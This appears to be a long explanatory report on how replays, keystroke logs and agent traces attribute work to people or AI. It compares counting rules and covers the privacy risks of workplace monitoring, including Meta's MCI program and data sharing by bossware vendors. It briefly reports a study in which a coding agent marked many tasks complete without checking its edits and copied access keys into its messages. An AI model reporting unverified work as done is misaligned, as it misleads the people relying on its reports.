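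Teachers are only moderately good at telling AI work from students' work when they see just the finished product. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 programs written by students or AI. They were right 69% of the time, with a false positive rate of 22%, and some were much better than others. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five raters from a university's admissions office read up to 100 essays each, and most could tell human and AI essays apart, though imperfectly.

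Replays seem to help reviewers a great deal in working out how people used AI. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people, mostly teaching assistants and tutors, questions about how programmers had used AI, such as which functions it had written and who had relied on it most. Their average accuracy score was 0.79 out of 1 with an edit timeline that marked the AI's code in colour, and 0.31 with only the final code and the chat logs. The questions took about 14 minutes either way.

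They also seem to have overrated what they learned from the chat logs. They got most of the answers wrong with the logs, yet rated their understanding at 4.5 on a seven-point scale. They rated it at 5.9 with the timeline, and the difference was not statistically significant. An employer who plans to read the analyst's chat history should probably worry about making the same mistake.

But the questions were mostly about things the timeline displayed, and the correct answers presumably came from the same data. The study therefore measured how well people read a record of AI use, not how well they would judge a case where someone had tried to hide their AI use.

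Provena, a replay tool that colours typed and pasted code differently, could eventually provide such a test. A programming course at a large American university required it in spring 2026, but the instructors did not use it to accuse anyone because its accuracy was untested. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, one of whom designed the tool, half of the 73 students worried that it would make innocent habits look suspicious. *How to Identify AI-Assisted Writing Patterns*, by the replay toolmaker Process Feedback, recommends a short meeting in which the student writes something similar as the most dependable check.

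Video doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The Duolingo proctors could see video of the candidates, but at first they rejected only half of the fake copying alerts.

AI models can review logs much faster than people. Zhu and colleagues gave three of them the activity logs of 37 writing sessions and asked whether a person or an AI agent had been operating the editor. They compared the models' answers with those of a small detector they had trained for this task.

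| Reviewer | Agents caught, out of 20 | People wrongly flagged, out of 17 | Seconds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Humanly's own detector | 17 | 0 | 0.002 |

The sample is so small that a detector that wrongly flagged 16% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of clearing all 17. The test also covers only whether a person was at the keyboard, so an analyst who retyped a chatbot's paragraph by hand would correctly pass.

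### The analyst's paragraph

Jelson, Jang and colleagues have come closest to testing replays on work like hers. In *NIRVANA* (2026), they had 77 American college students write an essay in an editor with ChatGPT built in, and recorded the keystrokes, the pastes and the whole conversation. They then calculated two ratios for each student:

- The human contribution ratio is the share of words in the final text that the person typed.
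- The human edit ratio is the person's share of all the words added or deleted along the way. Deleting the AI's words counts as the person's work.

Suppose the analyst pastes in the assistant's 90 words, then deletes 60 of them the next morning and types 60 of her own. Her contribution ratio is 60 out of 90, or 67%. She added 60 words and deleted 60, and the assistant added 90, so her edit ratio is 120 out of 210, or 57%. If she had left the pasted paragraph alone, both ratios would be zero.

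Now suppose she had written her own 90-word paragraph first, asked the assistant to polish it and replaced hers with the result. Her contribution ratio would again be zero, but her edit ratio would be 180 out of 270, or 67%. The edit ratio improves on counting the words in the final text, and it requires a record of the process.

The replays showed contributions that the ratios could miss. One student's figures suggested an even partnership with ChatGPT. Two of the researchers, who teach writing, watched the replay and concluded that ChatGPT was the main author, because it had written the draft and chosen the position, and the student had made small changes. Another student counted as a "lead author" because they typed the essay independently, but they had taken ideas from ChatGPT's answer to the essay question. The researchers could trace those ideas only because the conversation had taken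 place inside their editor.

The analyst's employer can't count on a replay to show all the help the analyst had. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a writer who accepts an AI's outline but writes every sentence. If the outline is on another device, a replay will show only typing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates can't rule out help from outside the platform.

In the analyst's case, a replay would show 90 words appearing at once and her replacing 60 of them with her own the next morning. Video would also show what she asked the assistant. But the paragraph's point was that sales fell because a competitor had opened a depot nearby, and the recording would look the same whether she thought of that herself or got it from a colleague over lunch or a chatbot on her phone.

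## Can logs of AI agents show which parts the AI made?

A replay can show that a block of text appeared all at once, but a reviewer may still have to guess where it came from. An agent trace shows the source of anything an agent writes straight into a file, because the agent's software logs each change. If an agent writes the script behind the analyst's figures, her employer can use the trace to identify the agent's lines and credit her with the rest.

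Some tools calculate the human share by subtraction. *agentdiff* counts the lines in a file, subtracts those its log attributes to an AI, and reports the rest as human. Another program, tracevault_core's *gitai.rs*, also treats any added line missing from the AI's log as human. Both therefore count AI-written lines as human when the log misses them.

### The Agent Trace format

Cursor released version 0.1.0 of Agent Trace in January 2026 as a request for comments, so the details may still change. Suppose the analyst's agent writes lines 30 to 45 of sales.py, and she saves the project as a commit, Git's term for a saved version. A record of those lines could contain the following.

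| Field | Required | The analyst's record |
|---|---|---|
| Format version, identifier, time | Yes | 0.1.0, a random code, 2:30 pm |
| File | Yes | sales.py |
| Conversation | Yes | One conversation with her agent |
| Line range | Yes | 30 to 45 |
| Contributor | No | AI, with the model's name |
| Link to the conversation | No | A web address |
| Revision | No | The commit's 40-character code |
| Tool | No | The code editor and its version |
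| Content hash | No | A fingerprint of lines 30 to 45 |

The contributor label (human, AI, mixed or unknown) normally applies to everything one conversation produced, though a single range can have its own label, for example if one agent handed over to another. Every range must belong to a conversation, so code that the analyst writes without consulting an AI would usually not be recorded. The "human" label will probably be rare, and it is an assumption that the unlisted lines are hers.

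To find out who wrote a particular line, Cursor gives three steps:

1. Use the version-control system's blame command to find the revision that last changed the line.
2. Find the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range in the record that contains the line.

Later edits make this slightly harder. Suppose the analyst adds ten lines at the top of sales.py, so that the agent's line 40 becomes line 50. Git's blame command still identifies the original commit, but the record uses the line numbers from that commit. Someone who looks for line 50 in the record will find it outside the range and wrongly conclude that the analyst wrote it. They need to look for line 40, the original number, which blame can also report.

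Step 2 needs a revision, but that field is optional, and Cursor's minimal example omits it. A record without a revision is useless for the lookup unless the tool stores the record alongside the commit.

The content hash identifies code even after someone has moved it, but it changes if the analyst alters a single character. Because one hash covers the whole range, renaming one variable would break the link for all 16 of the agent's lines.

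In April 2026 Thoughtworks (2026) advised software teams to assess tools that use the format, and noted that the coding agents Cline and OpenCode support it. It also named Git AI, an extension to Git, as an implementation. The con/serve project's page *git ai* says only that the format and Git AI take similar approaches and may converge. That seems more accurate, since Git AI stores its logs in its own format and uses different labels.

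### How Git AI works

One of Git AI's founders started it after trying to find out how much of their own code came from AI. According to Git AI's version 1.0 announcement, the dashboards of Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines the agents inserted, and the totals were never close to the number of added lines GitHub showed for the founder. An agent may write a function three times before anyone saves it, and later edits may remove it. A useful count therefore has to follow each line from the agent to the commit and through later edits.

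Git AI does this in three steps:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, it takes a snapshot, called a checkpoint, and marks anything that has changed since the last one as the person's.
2. Just after the edit, it takes another checkpoint and marks the new changes as the agent's.
3. When the person commits, it merges the checkpoints into a log of which session wrote which lines, and attaches the log to the commit as a Git note, a text that travels with the commit without altering it.

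Its makers reject any attempt to guess from the code itself whether an AI wrote it. They also avoid keyloggers.

The current version of Git AI classifies every added line as human, AI or unknown, according to its *CLI Reference*. In the documentation's sample output, a commit adds 93 lines, of which Git AI attributes 81 to AI and eight to a person, and lists four as unknown. A tool that subtracted the AI's lines from the total would attribute 12 lines to the person, because it would count the four unknown lines as theirs.

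Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which sells the coding agent Codex. A September headline on Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) said OpenAI had hired the founders to help Codex "prove its ROI" (return on investment). OpenAI therefore has an interest in a high AI share. So far the counting rule doesn't seem to reflect that interest, since a line stops counting as the AI's once a person edits it, and the code is open for anyone to check. But customers have reason to watch for changes to the rule.

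### Is the AI's share 60%, 70% or 80%?

Suppose the agent writes 80 lines of the analyst's script. She edits 20 of them and adds 20 of her own, so the finished script has 100 lines, 60 of them the agent's alone. Even with a perfect log, the AI's share depends on how one counts the 20 lines she edited.

Git AI would count the 20 lines she edited as hers, making the AI's share 60%. Splitting them equally gives 70%. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool from the University of Gothenburg that often counts such lines as the AI's. The tool compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the block still counts as the AI's, so small edits such as renaming variables would leave the share at 80%. If she had rewritten the 20 lines completely, the share would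 fall to 60%.

Timing can give a fourth answer. GitKraken's *AI-Assisted Percentage* marks a commit as AI-assisted if the developer prompted Claude within a set period around it, and counts every line in the pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared project) as AI-assisted. The analyst's script would count as 100% AI-assisted.

| Rule | Lines counted as AI, out of 100 | AI's share |
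|---|---|---|
| Edited lines are the person's (Git AI) | 60 | 60% |
| Edited lines count half | 60 + 10 | 70% |
| Edited lines stay the AI's (Tracybot, for small edits) | 60 + 20 | 80% |
| All lines count if the person used AI at about that time (GitKraken) | 100 | 100% |

Agent Trace avoids the choice by labelling the 20 lines "mixed". An employer could then report three numbers, 60, 20 and 20, which is better than any single percentage, though anyone who wants one percentage still has to choose a rule.

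Albu and colleagues tested their rule by showing screenshots of five cases to 24 people, 19 of whom had at most two years of professional experience. In four of the cases, more than 83% agreed with the tool's attribution, which suggests that people find it natural to keep crediting a line to the AI after a small edit. Some participants thought a choice between human and agent was too simple for code that one wrote and the other changed, and asked for several layers of authorship.

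The bigger problem is that the size of an edit is a poor measure of its value. If the agent's script counts one quarter's sales twice, the analyst might correct it by changing one word, and that could easily be the most valuable edit in the file. A similarity rule would probably still credit the line to the AI. Git AI's rule would credit it to her, but it would also credit her with a line in which she had only renamed a variable.

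The gap between counting rules can exceed 20 points. In an example from an older description of Git AI, 76 of 104 added lines came from AI. The person accepted only 47 of those unchanged, so the AI's share was 73% or 45%, depending on whether the rule counts all the AI's lines or only the unchanged ones. That version had a "mixed" category, which the current one lacks.

Accepted AI lines can exceed 100% of merged lines because one count is taken when lines are accepted and the other when they are merged, as *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines* explains. It is published by Span, a company that sells software metrics. If the analyst accepts 80 lines, deletes them, accepts another 80 and finally merges 100, the figure is 160%.

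Customers can't always find out how a tool classifies an AI-written line that a person has edited. A user asked about this in a thread on Cursor's forum, *AI Code Tracking API's Core Data Mechanism*, and a reply said that the editor tracks such edits too. The user then asked whether the edited line counted as human or mixed, but the thread has no answer.

The percentages that technology companies announce have the same weakness. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. The paper compares this with a 2025 statement by Microsoft's chief executive, who put the figure at 20% to 30% for some repositories, and notes that the two measured different things. It's hard to say what either figure means without knowing how the company counts edited lines.

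### What 45 real sessions contained

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. *Soei*, by Khan and Kumar K S (2026) of Intel, checks every transcript of GitHub Copilot's agent mode on Khan's computer. The transcripts contain 102,233 records from 45 sessions between April and October 2026, covering ordinary work on hardware testing, web portals and data pipelines. The study is presented as a pilot, and it covers only one developer and one product, so the rates may be very different elsewhere.

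The agent asked to change a file 3,548 times, and in 40 of those cases (1.1%) the log has no confirmation that the change succeeded. A logger that recorded edits when the agent requested them would credit the AI with 40 changes that never happened. Waiting for confirmation is an easy way to avoid this small error. Git AI shouldn't have this problem, because it compares the files before and after each edit.

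Linking related sessions was harder. An agent may write a plan in one session and the code in another, so Khan and Kumar K S looked for sessions that read a file last changed by a different session. They found 24 linked pairs. A simpler rule, which links two sessions if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end, flagged seven pairs, only six of which were among the 24. In half of the links, more than 8.8 days passed between writing the file and reading it. The study matched files by name, so some links may be false if something overwrote the file in between, but the ten-minute rule would have to perform much better than these results suggest to be usable.

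This could decide whether the record includes the analyst's main contribution. Suppose she spends an hour with an agent on 1 October working out which comparison her client needs, and the agent saves the plan. On 9 October she opens a new session and types "build what's in the plan". With a timing rule, her employer would see only the second conversation, in which she did almost nothing.

Tools can also miss data from long sessions. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day, and a tool that reloaded at most two megabytes of each transcript would miss 48.1% of the data.

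Khan and Kumar K S also estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing files, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark. These results depend heavily on what counts as a check. Khan's first set of rules for identifying checks put the share of unchecked exchanges at 42.1%, partly because it missed quick tests that the agent ran in unusual ways. His fourth set put it at 25.1% before a correction for remaining errors.

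The log also leaves out any testing the developer did by hand. If an exchange has no recorded check, nobody may have checked it, or the person may have done all the checking. These possibilities lead to opposite conclusions about the person's contribution.

Strings that looked like passwords or access keys appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Most were repetitions, and the 208 clearest matches came from only five distinct keys, which the agent kept copying into its messages and commands. Even so, a firm that stores such logs to settle who wrote what will also store working keys to its systems.

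Khan and Kumar K S built a reduced log, or ledger, that took up 20% as much space as the transcripts (15.2 megabytes instead of 76.1). It stored no prompts, messages, commands or code, and a search for credentials found none. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain, and the program detected the change when they tried it. But a sample entry has a scrambled file name and no line numbers. A ledger like this could show that an agent's session changed sales.py, but it couldn't help choose between 60%, 70% and 80%, and it wouldn't record what the analyst asked for.

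### Lines under the wrong name

Most errors in these logs come from changes that the logger didn't capture. Albu and colleagues don't try to identify code written by any AI other than the agents their tool supports. If the 20 lines that the analyst "added" to the script came from a chatbot in her browser, the AI's true share would be 80%, counting edited lines as hers, but the log would still show 60%.

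The records have gaps even for supported tools. In June 2026 Git AI fixed one that affected edits in Cursor, and began to attribute a person's edits in Visual Studio, a widely used code editor (Git AI, 2026). Anyone comparing the AI's share of the code in May and July would have to allow for these changes.

An agent can also write a script that writes the code. Cursor says those lines should still be credited to the agent, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. Git AI covers files that agents create with system commands, but warns that this may fail if the agent isn't working from the project's main folder.

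Developers' declarations are no more complete. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, inferred who wrote each specification from the labels that students and agents attached to their commits, but it acknowledges that unlabelled commits may also have come from an agent.

Other errors arise later, because developers often tidy their commit history before sharing it. For example, they may rebase (replay their commits on top of a colleague's newer work) or squash several commits into one. Git gives each commit an ID that depends on its contents and history, so both operations create new commits with new IDs. Records that refer to the old IDs then no longer match the shared history. The Agent Trace specification leaves this problem to toolmakers.

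Git AI rewrites its notes after each such operation, usually within a tenth of a second. It still loses track of which parts the AI made when someone renames a file with Git's rename command or rewrites a project's history in bulk. Tracking merges made on the GitHub website requires extra software.

Reformatting can cause a similar error in the three-step lookup. Many teams run programs that standardise spacing and line breaks. If the analyst runs one over sales.py, blame will show her formatting commit as the last change to every line the program touched, and no AI record will match that commit. According to Git AI, formatting doesn't change a line's attribution from the AI to the person. Cursor's format lets a tool list the formatters that ran but doesn't specify how to adjust for them.

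A cryptographic signature doesn't help with any of this. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature on a log shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the log is complete or its statements true. Someone can also still delete the whole log. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing releases. Their paper proposes a signed log but doesn't report any use of it.

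### Contributions that leave no lines

*Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase that AI wrote entirely. The AI's share of the lines would be 100% whether the person behind the project had spent months specifying and testing it or had typed a single request. The study therefore traces each block of code back to the commit and the event that prompted it, rather than comparing human and AI lines.

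The analyst's afternoon with the two rejected drafts was a milder case of the same problem, since none of her decisions would have appeared as a line under her name. A tool that counts only added lines also misses deletions. If the agent writes 300 lines and she cuts 200 that the client doesn't need, the remaining 100 all count as the AI's.

JetBrains' *ai activity and impact* describes a dashboard that separately counts the suggested lines developers rejected. This count is a weak measure of judgement, because a developer who rejects 500 lines might have high standards or might have written a vague prompt.

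*"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, guidance from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, treats the person who made the substantive creative choices as the author, even if an AI drafted some of the functions that the person then selected, edited and reviewed. This standard is much closer than a line count to what the analyst's client is paying for. Someone has to judge which choices were substantive, which can't be done by counting lines. Cursor's specification is consistent with this, since it leaves out both legal ownership and the quality of the work.

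The conversation is the best evidence of such choices in an agent trace. Albu and colleagues built their tool around it because the request that finally changes the code is often something like "Go with the first option". For two of the three agents it supports, the tool attaches up to five earlier prompts that changed no files, along with the agent's replies. A reader can click on a line to see which options the agent offered and which one the developer chose. The tool can also export the exchange as a record of a design decision, but leaves the section on reasons blank for the developer to fill in.

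This would help the analyst, but the conversation includes only what a person told the agent, and people have no reason to tell an agent everything they considered. Someone who compares two options for an hour and someone who picks one at random can both type "Go with the first option". If the analyst's employer started to reward long, thoughtful prompts, she could also write them for show.

Kainan and Hershman's proposed log has a required field for an accountable owner and an optional one for reviewers. Neither field measures contribution, but a firm that mainly wants to know who is responsible for a faulty figure may need little else.

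### The person's words in the AI's log

An agent trace is useful for judging contribution when it includes the conversation, but half of that conversation is the person's own words. A prompt record in Git AI also contains the person's name next to the messages. People sometimes present agent traces as the unintrusive option because they record what a machine does, but this is true only of a bare list of line ranges.

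Some proposals would share those words widely. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) suggests copying prompts and replies into the commit message, along with the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Some employers might treat that number as a performance measure. In the paper's example, the user asks for a small space below a title and then for a larger one. Those prompts are harmless, but everyone with access to the project could read every prompt for as long as the project exists, including the one in which the analyst admits that she doesn't understand the client's accounts.

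Since version 1.0, Git AI has kept transcripts outside the code repository, partly to stop personal data and secrets from leaking into it. Its paid version for teams offers statistics on individual contributors, including who uses agents effectively. In the Gothenburg survey, some participants warned that companies could misuse this kind of tracing to monitor developers.

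## What else do these records reveal about the person?

A record that could settle who wrote the analyst's report would also reveal a good deal about her. Someone could use her typing rhythm to identify her or to guess that she has an illness. The recording of her screen would include messages from people who never agreed to be recorded, and her prompts would show what she needed help with.

### Typing rhythm

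The keystroke timings that help to separate composing from copying also differ between typists. In *TypeNet* (2021), Acien, Morales and colleagues used these timings to recognise people in a collection of 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers. Their neural network scores how alike two samples of typing are. On ordinary keyboards its equal error rate was 2.2%, meaning that at one cut-off score it rejected 2.2% of the true matches and accepted 2.2% of the false ones. On touchscreens the rate was 9.2%.

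Suppose the analyst's firm removes the names from its keystroke logs, and someone with an older sample of her typing wants to find her. In a firm of 1,000, about 22 colleagues would also pass the test, so this would only narrow the search. In a team of 20, there is about a two in three chance that nobody else would pass. The searcher could also ignore the test's cut-off and take the closest match.

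These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each volunteer copied 15 sentences in one sitting, whereas an employee's typing varies between days, keyboards and tasks. Even so, a firm can't assume that deleting the names makes its logs anonymous.

Key timings can also be a sign of illness. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016), Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues recorded the typing of 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 without it. Their software used only how long each person held the keys, and it separated the groups with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for a finger-tapping test that clinicians use.

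That is impressive for a program that needs no special equipment, but it would make a terrible screening test for an office. With an AUC of 0.81, a test that caught 13 of every 20 people with early Parkinson's would wrongly flag roughly 20% of everyone else. At those rates, a firm with 10,000 staff, 20 of whom had the disease, would flag 13 ill people and 1,996 healthy ones. Only about one flagged employee in 155 would have Parkinson's.

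Researchers have also looked for signs of tiredness and mood. In *Identifying Emotional States using Keystroke Dynamics* (2011), Epp, Lippold and Mandryk logged people's ordinary computer use and asked them from time to time how they felt. Their classifiers for states such as tiredness, nervousness and sadness were 77% to 88% accurate. The study was small, and the classifiers were trained on people's own reports of their moods, which an employer wouldn't normally have.

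None of this works from a simple count of keystrokes, so an employer who kept only the count would avoid these risks.

### What appears on a screen

Software that takes a screenshot every ten minutes will usually miss a two-minute visit to a chatbot, but over a year it will almost certainly capture some of the analyst's private business. If she opens her bank's website for two minutes once a week, 48 weeks of screenshots will show the page nearly ten times on average, and the chance that none of them show it is about one in 45,000.

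A screen also shows other people's information, such as a client's accounts, a colleague's message about a divorce or a job applicant's CV. The analyst may have accepted the recording when she took the job, but the colleague and the applicant did not. ABC News describes a college writing teacher who discovered that an administrator checking on her was reading the papers her students had uploaded, some of which were personal essays.

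Continuous video makes all of this worse, for the same reason that it is better evidence of who wrote what. It leaves fewer gaps.

### What prompts give away

People ask an AI assistant about things they don't know. Suppose the analyst asks what "deferred revenue" means and then asks for a simpler explanation. A manager who reads the log may decide that she lacks the knowledge her job requires. But the log would be identical if she had known the term for years and wanted a plain definition for a client who didn't.

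Prompts also carry personal information that has little to do with the request. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied real conversations between the public and a chatbot, and found identifying details in 48% of requests for translation and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including the name and address at the top. The study also found sensitive subjects, such as drug use and sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers would miss. Those users were on a free public service and not at work, so the topics in office logs are probably less sensitive. People at work probably paste in whole documents too, and agent logs also contain the access keys that Khan and Kumar K S found.

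Prompts from many sessions can also be used to build a profile of the person who wrote them. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) built such profiles from 206 recorded sessions in which 13 developers worked with coding agents. They wanted agents to learn a developer's preferences, such as a liking for small changes, so that the developer wouldn't have to repeat them.

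The profiles took two steps to make:

1. A program collected everything the developer had written to the agent and used simple rules to describe their style of communication, working preferences and way of correcting mistakes.
2. A language model checked each statement against the logs and kept it only if messages from at least two different sessions supported it.

Huang and colleagues then had agents repeat tasks from held-back sessions, while another model played the developer. A third model scored the results out of 100. In the main comparison, the agents received one of four sets of instructions.

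| Instructions given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| No profile | 65.3 |
| The developer's own profile | 67.6 |
| Another developer's profile, chosen at random | 67.8 |
| One general profile drawn from all 13 developers | 68.4 |

Only the general profile's advantage over no profile was statistically significant. Since a stranger's profile worked as well as the developer's own, the profiles may have contained mostly good general programming advice. But a developer's own profile helped more when the earlier sessions were closely related to the new task.

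An employer who read one of these documents would probably not notice the problem, because the document would have the analyst's name at the top, quote her messages and look like a description of her. The standard of evidence is also low. If she told an agent on two busy days to skip the tests, the profile could list skipping tests as one of her habits.

These logs came from a collection of 8,866 sessions that developers had left in public code repositories, so nobody needed an employer's permission to get them.

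### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The largest known case of such recording in an office was Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which collected data to train AI agents, not to attribute work. But the data included much of what an employer would need to tell a person's work from an AI's, and Meta's employees found out a lot about what else it contained.

In April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work-related apps and websites. The company's AI agents were poor at basic operations such as choosing from dropdown menus, and employees could help by doing their normal work, according to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the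 data for no other purpose. A spokesperson ruled out using it for performance assessments, according to *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (Allwork.Space, 2026).

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees asked whether they could opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that they could not on a work laptop. The approved list included Gmail, and he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. Meta confirmed about 8,000 layoffs that week, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

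Flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urging staff to sign a petition appeared in several US offices on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Bosworth had told employees that the project had completed a privacy review. The *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* complained that nobody had shown employees one, and that executives had been allowed to opt out.

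DIGIT reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting, saying that no humans were reviewing the data and that Meta was removing content as far as possible.

On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that the programme was larger than Meta had first described. It covered more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days. Although Meta installed it only in the United States, it also recorded emails and direct messages that colleagues elsewhere sent to US staff.

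One employee analysed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and others repeated the analysis. She found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, anything copied to the clipboard, and the times when a computer went to sleep and woke up. She also found that MCI stored this material unencrypted. She thought such data could support a complete model of how someone does their job. A Meta spokesman called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't discuss the details.

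**In June**, Meta made some concessions. Employees could now pause the recording for 30 minutes, after which it resumed automatically. They could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive material, or if the software strained their internet connection or battery. Meta also said it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data, according to heise's *After protests*. The petition had more than 1,600 signatures by then and later passed 1,800.

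On 22 June, a Meta engineer reported that MCI data was open to everyone in the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the internal notice listed 45,000 database tables. The tables included full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. Meta suspended the programme the same day. It said it had no indication of improper access, and Bosworth conceded that the system had not met the standards in its own privacy review.

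Some accounts of the leak claim more than the evidence supports. Quartz (2026) lists personal tax and medical records among the exposed data, citing an employee. But Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) quotes the employee as writing that they and thousands of others had viewed such information on their work computers. MCI could have recorded it, but the comment doesn't establish that it did or that anyone saw it. The leak was a 2 on Meta's scale of security incidents, which runs from 0 (the worst) to 5.

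In September, MCI was still suspended but not cancelled, according to Business Standard. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It had not explained how it had used the data it already held, or whether it had trained any model on them.

### What monitoring companies pass on

Most employers buy their monitoring software rather than build it, so a second company also holds the records. Researchers from Northeastern, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Columbia tested what nine of these products do with workers' data (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*). The products were Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work.

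The researchers signed up as an employer, set up the software for workers, logged in as an employee and captured everything that the websites and apps sent to other companies, according to Northeastern University. All nine products sent out details such as names, email addresses and employers' names. The researchers counted 121 cases, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. Managers' data made up 76 of those cases.

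The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside web domains. Each product sent it to between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine products could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background.

Kaplan and colleagues point out that data brokers sell services that match email addresses to names, home addresses and phone numbers. Login times and networks can also show when and where someone works. In their public documents, only two of the nine companies named the outside firms they used, and both lists were incomplete.

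These findings are serious, but they are easy to exaggerate. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *'Bossware' Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* refers to "hundreds of outside companies", but the investigation counted 145 domains, including two that belong to Google (google.com and googletagmanager.com). Some recipients, such as the payment company Stripe, may only have been providing a service. The report doesn't list keystrokes or screenshots among the data the products shared, and it didn't follow what the recipients did with the data. *Worker's Data Should Not be a Business Asset*, an article from the investigation team, mentions lost jobs and lower pay as risks, but the tests could not show that either had happened.

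Two of the companies disputed the findings in replies collected in techyes' *Bossware employer surveillance*. Deputy distinguished the advertising cookies on its public website from its secure application for employees. Stephanie Nguyen, one of the researchers, answered that they had followed a worker's whole route, starting from the login button on that website. This seems fair, since workers who have to log in there get the cookies too. Time Doctor said that it didn't share activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertisers or data brokers. That could well be true, but it doesn't rule out sending them a name and an email address.

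### How a record comes to hurt someone

Leaks are the most obvious way these records expose people. As far as anyone knows, the Meta leak stayed inside the company, but that still includes a worker's managers and rivals. Leaks from vendors can spread much further. In April 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that WorkComposer, a monitoring program, had left more than 21 million screenshots of employees' computers in online storage that anyone could open. The employers who bought the program could not have prevented this, however careful they were.

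Employers can also deliberately reuse records collected for another purpose. MCI is an example, if the employee's analysis was right that it drew on software Meta had installed for security. Emails that people wrote for work became training material for AI. After using chat logs to settle who wrote a report, the analyst's firm could use them again in her annual review or when choosing whom to make redundant. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that employers can now assemble "dossiers" and use them to punish workers or try to predict what they will do.

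A firm may also have to hand its records to someone else. If the client sues over the double-counted sales, its lawyers will probably ask for everything that shows how the report was produced. A keystroke log would include a sentence the analyst deleted, in which she wondered whether the figures were right. A chat log would include her questions about the accounts. Courts can also order the disclosure of records from people who have no part in a dispute. In November 2025, in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million of its users' ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. A firm cannot hand over a record it never made, or one it deleted on a normal schedule before any dispute arose.

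Wrong inferences can do harm even if nobody outside the firm sees the data and the firm uses them as promised. Suppose the analyst's computer goes to sleep for 40 minutes. She may have been reading a printed contract, talking to the client or seeing the dentist, but the log entry is the same in each case. Unlike a leak, a mistaken inference leaves no incident to investigate. Her manager may think slightly less of her, and she won't know there is anything to correct.

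Correct inferences can hurt people too. If a firm's software flagged one of the 13 employees who did have early Parkinson's, the employer might learn of the illness before the employee did.

### The employer's case

Employers have reasons to collect these data. Luke Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland, writes that supporters of monitoring software usually say it raises productivity and improves security, while critics say it spreads distrust and puts more pressure on workers. The security argument is stronger, because a firm can hardly find out who copied a client list if it keeps no logs of copying. An employer that has promised a client human-written analysis also needs some way to check that a person wrote it. The analyst might want a record too, in case someone wrongly accuses her of passing off an AI's work as her own.

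Zuckerberg made a different argument to Meta's employees. He said that AI models learn by watching clever people work, and that Meta's staff were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce the same data. Even if he was right, that is a reason to ask employees to take part, and perhaps to pay them for it, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't refuse.

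Not all monitoring is like this. According to Negrón, many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them.

Employers' safeguards differ a lot in how much they rely on trust. Meta promised to use the data only for training, but its staff had no way to check whether it would keep that promise. No report has shown that Meta broke it, though the exposed tables contained performance data. Limiting who can see the data works only if the permissions are set correctly every day. Meta announced such a limit in June, but later that month the tables were open to the whole company.

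Separating records from people's names may not hide whose they are, because private conversations tend to contain names and typing rhythm can help to identify a person without one. Meta told employees that it would "dissociate" the data from identifying information, and that it therefore could not look up or delete any individual's records. A determined colleague might still work out which records are an employee's, even though she can't get them deleted.

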